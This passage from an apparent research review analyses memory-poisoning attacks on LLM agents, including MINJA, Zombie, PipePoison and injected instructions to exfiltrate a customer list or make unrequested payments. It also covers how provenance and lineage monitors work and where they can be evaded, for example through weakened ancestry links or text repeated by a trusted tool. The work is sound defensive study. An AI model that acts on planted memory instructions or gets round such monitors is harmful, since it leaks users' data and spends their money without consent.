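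When they also removed or rebuilt every summary derived from the deleted message, nobody recovered a code. Doing this required a complete record of which messages had gone into which summary. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that summaries which discard detail often destroy this record. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes tracking which earlier messages were in the model's context whenever it wrote something, so that deletion can extend to text derived from a deleted message.

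Following every link can destroy a lot of genuine memory, so a store is much easier to clean later if its memories were written in small steps. Lin and colleagues tested LinEra, a system that counts everything the writer could see as a source of what it wrote. When the writer summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and the agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When the writer saw only four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the derived memories, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7.

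#### Learned skills

An agent that learns procedures from experience can pass on an error without copying any text. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) let an agent add skills over five rounds of command-line tasks, with no attacker involved. The success rate rose to 62.3% in the third round, then fell to 50.0% as flawed skills shaped later ones. Deleting the eight harmful source skills recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 percentage points lost, while deleting all their descendants as well recovered 6.7.

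In one case, a skill for resolving conflicts between versions of a file led to two further skills. Deleting the first skill did not remove the other two, and the agent kept failing four of seven related tasks.

With only 50 tasks and confidence intervals about 30 points wide, the measurements can't distinguish a recovery of 1.7 points from none. Going back to a saved copy of the skills from round three would restore the earlier state, although the agent would lose everything useful it had learned since. Shang and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that no later operation can restore that state.

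#### Repair in practice

When Chen, Xie and colleagues asked agents to repair their own memories, deleting too much was a bigger problem than deleting too little. They ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model, always with the same neutral request, which did not say which memory was false. Among cases where the false memory had entered the store, the agents removed or neutralised it in 86.3%, but in just 56.1% they also kept all the genuine memories they were supposed to keep.

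Repair success depended heavily on the surrounding agent software. With GPT-5.5 and A-MEM, full repair succeeded in 93% of cases on OpenClaw and 24% on Hermes. These rates may overstate the agents' ability to repair memory, because repair began from the store right after the injection, before later sessions could produce copies of the injected record.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested whether a mistake came back after a repair. They built 150 cases in which a faulty memory had led to a wrong answer, repaired the store, and asked the last question again. Among cases where the repair had first produced a correct answer, the agent failed the second time in 43.1% when the repair deleted every memory it had retrieved, 26.6% when the repair traced which steps depended on the faulty memory, and 7.1% when the agent also redid nearly all of its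 earlier work.

Leftover copies don't cause all of these failures. The failure rate was 19.7% even when the store was emptied completely, probably because the agent had also lost genuine facts that it needed. Few copies were contaminated. Of 143 memories that might have derived from a faulty one, 141 had independent support under the method's rather lenient rules.

Some injected content can't be deleted cleanly. *memorywire* (2026) describes a recovery test with 30 false entries of five kinds, one of which embeds an instruction in an otherwise genuine memory from a trusted source. No automatic method short of wiping the store removed any entries of this kind, because removing the instruction would also have destroyed the fact beside it. *memorywire* proposes setting such entries aside for a person to review.

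An operator can restore a saved copy of the entire store without tracing individual records, but has to know roughly when the injection happened and loses the genuine memories written after the copy was made. Old snapshots also contain records that people have since deleted. Lin and colleagues therefore require a restored store to respect later deletions. Otherwise, an operator who restores last month's copy to remove one injected record could bring back another that someone had already found and deleted.

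## From retrieval to changed behaviour

Once a search returns an injected record, the attack still depends on the model acting on it. In some studies, nearly every retrieved false statement changes the agent's behaviour, while in others about three quarters have no effect.

### Where attacks fail

As before, the end-to-end rate is a product, wru, where w is the write rate, r is the retrieval rate once the attacker's meaning is in the store, and u is the use rate once the search returns it. The same three rates divide the failures by stage:

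1 − wru = (1 − w) + w(1 − r) + wr(1 − u)

The terms on the right are the shares of cases lost at writing, retrieval and use. The table applies this to the plain, untuned texts that Yang and colleagues tested with GPT-5.6-Luna.

| Memory system | Lost at writing (%) | Lost at retrieval (%) | Retrieved but not used (%) | Attack works (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 1 | 9 | 69 | 21 |
| Memora | 2 | 12 | 66 | 20 |
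| Letta | 1 | 34 | 50 | 15 |
| Mem0 | 39 | 4 | 49 | 8 |
| Graphiti | 2 | 65 | 26 | 8 |

The write rate is a share of runs, while the other rates are shares of later sessions, so the split between the first two columns is approximate. On every system except Graphiti, the largest loss came after retrieval. Storage and retrieval therefore explain much of the difference between systems, but not most of the failures on A-MEM and Memora.

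### Records that lost the false statement

Zang and colleagues appear to find a similar loss after retrieval. They adapted MINJA, the attack by Dong and colleagues, to work through outside content. On average across their 12 set-ups, the agents stored the attacker's meaning in 58.3% of cases, retrieved a record derived from the attacker's text in 87.6%, and followed the attacker in 48.2%. The agents therefore seem to have ignored 45% of what they retrieved (1 − 48.2/87.6), and Zang and colleagues conclude that retrieving a record does not guarantee its use.

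Most of that gap could have arisen when the records were written. The retrieval figure includes records from which the memory writer had already removed the false statement, so the agent never received it. If the search returned these records and intact ones at the same rate, the false statement reached the model in about 51% of cases (58.3% × 87.6%). The agents followed it in 48.2% of cases, which would be about 94% of those in which they received it.

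A lower limit on how often the agents used the false statement doesn't need that assumption. The statement could have reached the model only in the 58.3% of cases where it was stored, so the agents must have followed it at least 83% of the time when they received it (48.2 / 58.3). Chance agreement hardly affects this, because unattacked agents met the attacker's aim in only 0.35% of cases.

The same calculation works for the other attacks in the study. ER-MIA writes records that resemble the expected question, Zombie uses ordinary content to hide a directive to remember something, and MemMorph disguises its records as technical facts. Sleeper comes from Pulipaka and colleagues, GhostWriter from Torres and colleagues, and PipePoison from the study itself.

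| Attack | Written (%) | Retrieved, intact or not (%) | Written × retrieved (%) | Used, end to end (%) | Used, as a share of written (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 58.3 | 87.6 | 51.1 | 48.2 | 83 |
| ER-MIA | 38.0 | 71.2 | 27.1 | 29.0 | 76 |
| Zombie | 23.1 | 61.4 | 14.2 | 18.7 | 81 |
| Sleeper | 40.6 | 80.5 | 32.7 | 35.7 | 88 |
| MemMorph | 63.0 | 85.8 | 54.1 | 54.3 | 86 |
| GhostWriter | 41.8 | 75.8 | 31.7 | 32.0 | 77 |
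| PipePoison | 76.1 | 94.2 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 96 |

For every attack, at least 80% of the failed cases had already failed at the writing stage. In this study the memory writer largely determines the outcome, whereas in the tests by Yang and colleagues it has little effect except on Mem0.

### When multiplying averages misleads

For six of the seven attacks, the end-to-end rate is higher than the write rate multiplied by the retrieval rate, even though the agent must also use the record. The product is too low because searches returned intact records more often than damaged ones. This is probably because the words stating a false budget also match a question about the budget, so a record that loses them is harder to find. In one pairing, Zombie's write rate of 25% and retrieval rate of 66% give a product of 16.5%, but the attack succeeded in 25% of cases, so nearly every false statement that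 entered the store must have taken effect. Some of the smaller differences could be judging errors, since the automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 93% to 95% of records.

Multiplying the average success rates of the stages can also underestimate an attack's overall success when some targets are much easier than others. Suppose all three stages always succeed on the same half of an attacker's targets and always fail on the rest. Each stage has an average success rate of 50%, so multiplying the three gives 12.5%, but the attack works on 50% of targets.

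The retrieval rates of Yang and colleagues already include write failures, so multiplying them by the write rates also counts those failures twice. For Mem0, multiplying the write rate of 60.8% by the retrieval rate of 56.7% gives 34%, which is too low for the share of records both written and retrieved. Once a write succeeded, retrieval succeeded roughly 93% of the time (56.7 / 60.8).

Measuring the stages on different samples creates a further problem. Pulipaka and colleagues define success by multiplying three yes-or-no outcomes for each case and averaging the products, but they mostly measured the stages separately. That was reasonable, because by their count Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the false instructions about agent actions, too few to show reliably what happens afterwards. Testing the stages separately shows which one is weak, but combining the results assumes that the memories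 an agent stores are typical of all the memories tested.

The rates for different stages are also easy to confuse. The abstract of *Hidden in Memory*, by Pulipaka and colleagues, gives 60–89% as the rate at which retrieved memories led to the attacker's intended actions, but the introduction gives the same range as the rate at which agents retrieved injected memories. The results support the abstract, because retrieval for related agent tasks was at least 94%.

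### False answers and unrequested actions

The attacks in the two studies require different behaviour from the agent after retrieval. In the tests by Zang and colleagues, the attacker falsifies the answer to a question that the user will ask, such as the budget for a party. The attack succeeds if the agent reads the false budget from memory and gives it as the answer, so the agent doesn't have to do anything beyond the user's request.

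Yang and colleagues mostly test unrequested actions. Besides the bank transfer and the hotel recommendation described earlier, the attacker's aims are an email to a fixed address and a direct message on Slack. The user's later tasks include creating a calendar event and deleting the largest file in a drive. An agent can do these tasks well without taking the unrequested step in the injected record.

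The denominators also differ. Zang and colleagues ask one question per case, chosen to match the false statement, while Yang and colleagues count every session after the injection. If the injection occurs in the first of ten sessions and the agent makes the attacker's transfer in one later session, the use rate is one in nine, or 11%, even though the attacker has received the money.

The choice of tasks affects how often an agent follows injected content, even when retrieval stays the same. In the mixed trajectories, Letta's agent received tuned injected content almost equally often within the attacker's field and outside it. When it received such content, the agent followed it in 66% of tasks within the field but only 12% of those outside. On A-MEM, the corresponding rates were 27% and 5%. Pulipaka and colleagues likewise found much lower use of false memories in unrelated conversations.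 Nobody has varied the type of goal, the choice of task and the unit of counting one at a time, so their separate effects remain unknown.

Damaged records, as in the MINJA example, may also explain some of the MemoryDojo cases in which a model appeared not to follow a retrieved instruction. Yang and colleagues count retrieval as successful even if it returns only a fragment of the attacker's meaning. With tuned texts, Mem0 and Graphiti, which return extracted facts instead of whole sessions, had the two lowest conditional use rates on all four models tested. An extracted fact could mention the attacker's hotel but omit the instruction to recommend it.

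### What tuning changed

Tuning raised use far more than it raised retrieval. On Letta, the conditional use rate rose from 23.59% to 64.06%, while the retrieval rate rose from 64.88% to 72.21%. Multiplying the old value of one rate by the new value of the other shows how much each change could account for. In the table, the two middle columns are calculated this way, and the outer ones are measured.

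| Memory system | Plain text, end to end (%) | If only retrieval had changed (%) | If only use had changed (%) | Tuned text, end to end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0 | 21.8 | 42.3 | 44.0 |
| Letta | 15.3 | 17.0 | 41.6 | 46.3 |
| Memora | 20.4 | 22.0 | 27.6 | 29.8 |
| Mem0 | 7.9 | 10.0 | 16.6 | 21.0 |
| Graphiti | 7.8 | 7.1 | 10.2 | 9.3 |

Higher use accounts for most of the gain on every system. The automated search chose texts by how often agents followed them in later practice tasks, so it could improve whichever stage was limiting an attack. On A-MEM, plain texts already had 90% retrieval, which left little room for improvement, but only 21% use. The tuned texts show that much of the model's apparent resistance depended on the attacker's wording, so a defender who tested only plain texts might mistake the model itself for a reliable safeguard.

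The same tuned texts had very different effects on other models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta returned injected content in every later session, but the agent followed it in only 15%. With GPT-5.6-Luna, Letta returned it less often, in 72% of sessions, but the agent followed it in 46% of all sessions. GPT-5.4-mini followed retrieved content 50% of the time on Memora and less than 1% of the time on Graphiti. Yang and colleagues changed the memory system's model together with the agent's model, so these differences reflect changes in both what the agent read and how it responded.

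### Wording that helps one stage and hurts another

An attacker uses the same text for all three stages, and wording that helps at one stage can hurt at another. Zang and colleagues measured this with the Zombie, Sleeper, MemMorph and GhostWriter attacks, using 100 cases and four memory systems. When they revised the texts to match likely questions more closely, the average write success rate fell from 59.4% to 47.3%. Words added for the search leave less room for the false statement in a short record, and the memory writer may keep those words instead of the statement.

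Rewriting also made the texts harder to retrieve. When Zang and colleagues put the original texts directly into the store, searches returned them in 93.1% of cases. After the memory writers had processed the same texts, the rate fell to 77.9%. Attackers and researchers who skip the writing stage when they test retrieval will therefore overestimate it.

A fall at writing from 59.4% to 47.3% means that retrieval has to improve by a factor of about 1.26 to offset the loss, if use stays the same. If the tuned texts had a final retrieval rate of 77.9%, tuning would help only if the rate for the untuned texts had been below about 62%. The study does not report that starting rate, so it is unclear whether tuning for retrieval helped these attacks overall.

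In PipePoison, an automated search worked better when it treated the stages as a chain. When the search was scored only on whether the whole attack succeeded, end-to-end use reached 43%. Scoring each stage separately raised it to 52%. Use reached 73% when the search also followed the order of the stages, working on retrieval only after writing had largely succeeded. These results come from a target with the same set-up as the attacker's practice system. Pushing the search beyond its default setting raised use to 91% on that target but lowered it from 67–69% to 46–58% on targets with different set-ups.

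A change in how often an attacker's text is written to memory can carry over almost fully to how often the agent uses it. When Zang and colleagues increased the number of items that a tool returned from one to ten, the other items diluted the attacker's text. Write success fell from 75–83% to 52–61%, and end-to-end use fell from 71–76% to 47–52%. The strongest defence in the study had only a slightly larger effect, although here the agent was just reading more ordinary material.

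Tuning an attack for later tasks can also make it less successful in the first session. On Graphiti, this tuning reduced first-session success from 23% to 4%, while success in later sessions rose slightly.

### Labelling records by origin

If a defence doesn't affect writing or retrieval but lowers the end-to-end rate, it must be changing how the agent uses what it retrieves. Provenance labels, which record where an entry came from, come close to testing this. Zang and colleagues marked every memory derived from a tool as untrusted, and the agent gave these memories less weight when planning. Retrieval barely changed, but the end-to-end rate fell from 67–73% to 51–56%.

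A record's origin therefore had some effect on the agents' behaviour, but the labels prevented only about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A general instruction to distrust retrieved memories had a similar or slightly weaker effect, leaving end-to-end use at 53–61%. In both cases, the weight given to a record still depends on the model. Some outside material is also worth trusting, since a user who asks an agent to read a hotel's confirmation email wants it to remember the booking.

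In a stricter design, software outside the model checks each consequential action, such as a payment, and blocks it if it is based on a record of untrusted origin. Zang and colleagues cite two such designs in connection with their provenance labels, but they tested only the labels, so the 51–56% figure is little evidence of how well the stricter designs work.

### Authority that rewriting cannot raise

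*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) starts from the problem that an agent can lose track of where untrusted content came from. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent summarises the page in its own words, so the note looks like its own work. Weeks later the user asks about backups, and the agent sends the list. A trusted tool can also hide the origin of text by repeating what an attacker gave it, and several planted records can appear to confirm one another.

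In Louck's system, when the agent writes a record, a monitor labels it according to the channel its content came through. Content from the user or a trusted tool can authorise actions, while the agent's own notes can inform the agent. Outside content is labelled untrusted and cannot authorise any action. Anything derived from it keeps that label, however harmless the new wording looks.

Before a consequential action, the monitor finds the value that matters for security, such as the payee. If that value came from an untrusted record, the action goes ahead only in two situations:

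- At least two independent trusted sources confirm the value. For a supplier's new bank account, these might be the company's own registry and the bank.
- The user approves that exact action. The approval works once and covers a particular tool, value and amount, so an attacker cannot switch the payee afterwards.

#### What the guarantee covers

Louck proves that, in a small model of the system, no untrusted record can cause a consequential action without one of these two kinds of approval. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources, and a program checked all 3,270 of its reachable states. Louck also argues that the result holds for any number of records and sessions. A program checked the central step of that argument, but the extension to any size is still proved by hand.

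The proof assumes that the monitor labels every channel correctly. In Louck's tests with a threshold of two, one compromised source could not get an attack through. Two independently compromised sources let 67% of attacks through, and raising the threshold to three stopped them. Two sources that relied on the same supplier were just as dangerous until the monitor counted them as one. An operator therefore needs to know where each trusted source gets its information.

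In tests with eight models, undefended agents carried out the attacker's action in 84% of direct attacks and 68% of attacks that hid the origin. The monitor stopped all of these attacks, as well as every attack in a test on Mem0, where undefended agents failed in half of the 96 episodes. Mem0's rewriting did not remove the labels because the monitor stored them separately from the text that Mem0 changes.

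These zeros follow almost directly from the rule, because the benchmark gives the monitor correct labels. The results show how often an agent would otherwise have acted and that the software applies the rule as intended, but they provide little evidence about how often a real system would mislabel its channels.

#### What it costs

Louck reports no loss of usefulness, but only for legitimate actions that had enough trusted confirmation. When a legitimate action relied on outside content without that confirmation, the monitor always prompted the user for approval, while an undefended agent went ahead. When Louck removed confirmation by trusted sources, the agents' success on ordinary tasks fell from 96% to 77%. Louck has not measured how often two independent sources exist for everyday actions. If they rarely do, users will face many approval requests and may start accepting them without reading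 them.

The monitor must also trace a value to the record it came from. One of Louck's studies did this by comparing text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. A model could also assemble a payee's details from fragments in several records, as in the split attacks described earlier, and the monitor might not trace the result to any of them.

### Following a record's ancestry

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, describe a system that tracks how records descend from one another. Each entry has a cryptographic signature and links to the earlier entries that were in the model's context when the agent wrote it. Each link from a parent p to a new entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the parent influenced the new text. Trust levels run from 0 for the user's own entries to 3 for outside content, and a new entry takes the worst level among its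 strongly linked parents:

level(c) = max of level(p) over all parents with w(p, c) > τ

where τ is a threshold chosen by the operator. The system then refuses a sensitive action if the records behind it descend from outside content. The agent can still use those records to answer questions.

Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of rewrites, provided that every link in the chain is stronger than a threshold τ. But if the weights in a chain of summaries fall by 30% at each step, from 0.90 to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22, and τ = 0.3, the label survives four rewrites and disappears at the fifth. An entry with no strong parent counts as trusted, so an attacker who can make the links look weak can get past the check.

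The simplest remedy is to give every record in the context a weight of 1. Labels then persist for any τ below 1, but an entry becomes untrusted whenever the context included an outside document, even if that document had no influence on it. A stricter mode closes another gap by refusing sensitive actions based on a record with no known parents. In a small test of four harmless workflows, this mode blocked the one in which the user had saved an instruction directly.

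#### Checking single values

Ouyang and Hou check each value in a sensitive action separately. To pay a bill, the agent may take the recipient and the amount from the bill but not from a stranger's note in the same context. If the note has changed the recipient, the software restores the one on the bill. This method allowed nine of 13 legitimate actions that mixed trusted and untrusted material, and it blocked all the attacker's values. Refusing every sensitive action while untrusted text is in view would have blocked all 13.

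The main tests use scripted agents, so their success rates of 0% and 100% show only that the mechanism works as designed. The tests with live models are small. GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials without the defence and in none with it, but the true rate with the defence could still be as high as 16%.

In a harder test on six banking tasks, the agent treated tool output as trusted instructions. The attack succeeded on all six tasks without the defence and on none with it. The agent completed two of the six user tasks when the defence only refused payments, and four when it could also replace false values. The replacement values came from the benchmark's own answers, but a real system would need a trusted source for them. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since checking eight retrieved records took less than a millisecond.

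Louck argues that systems based on ancestry are unsafe because rewriting can break the links to the original source. In Louck's imitation of such a system, attacks that went through the agent's own summaries succeeded 78% of the time, but that test assumes the summary has lost its link to the source. The simplest setting in Ouyang and Hou's system links a summary to everything the agent had just retrieved, so it should resist this attack better than the imitation did. Text repeated by a trusted tool is a more serious weakness. Attacks using it succeeded 74% of the time in Louck's test, even when the imitation refused actions with unclear origins, because the link to the trusted tool was genuine.

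### Influence without an action

Both designs control only actions, so an injected record can still affect what the agent tells the user. Three of the four goals that Yang and colleagues tested involve an email, a payment or a message, which either system could check. The fourth is a hotel recommendation in the agent's reply, which neither would block. They would also let through the false party budget in the tests by Zang and colleagues, because answering a question is not a sensitive action.

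Louck found that false memories continued to influence answers at a high rate under every defence tested, including the new one. Louck proposes showing users where the information came from, so that a user who sees that a hotel recommendation came from the hotel's own website can discount it. But the record stays in memory, and if the user later asks the agent to book that hotel, the request comes from the user and there are no grounds for the monitor to block it.
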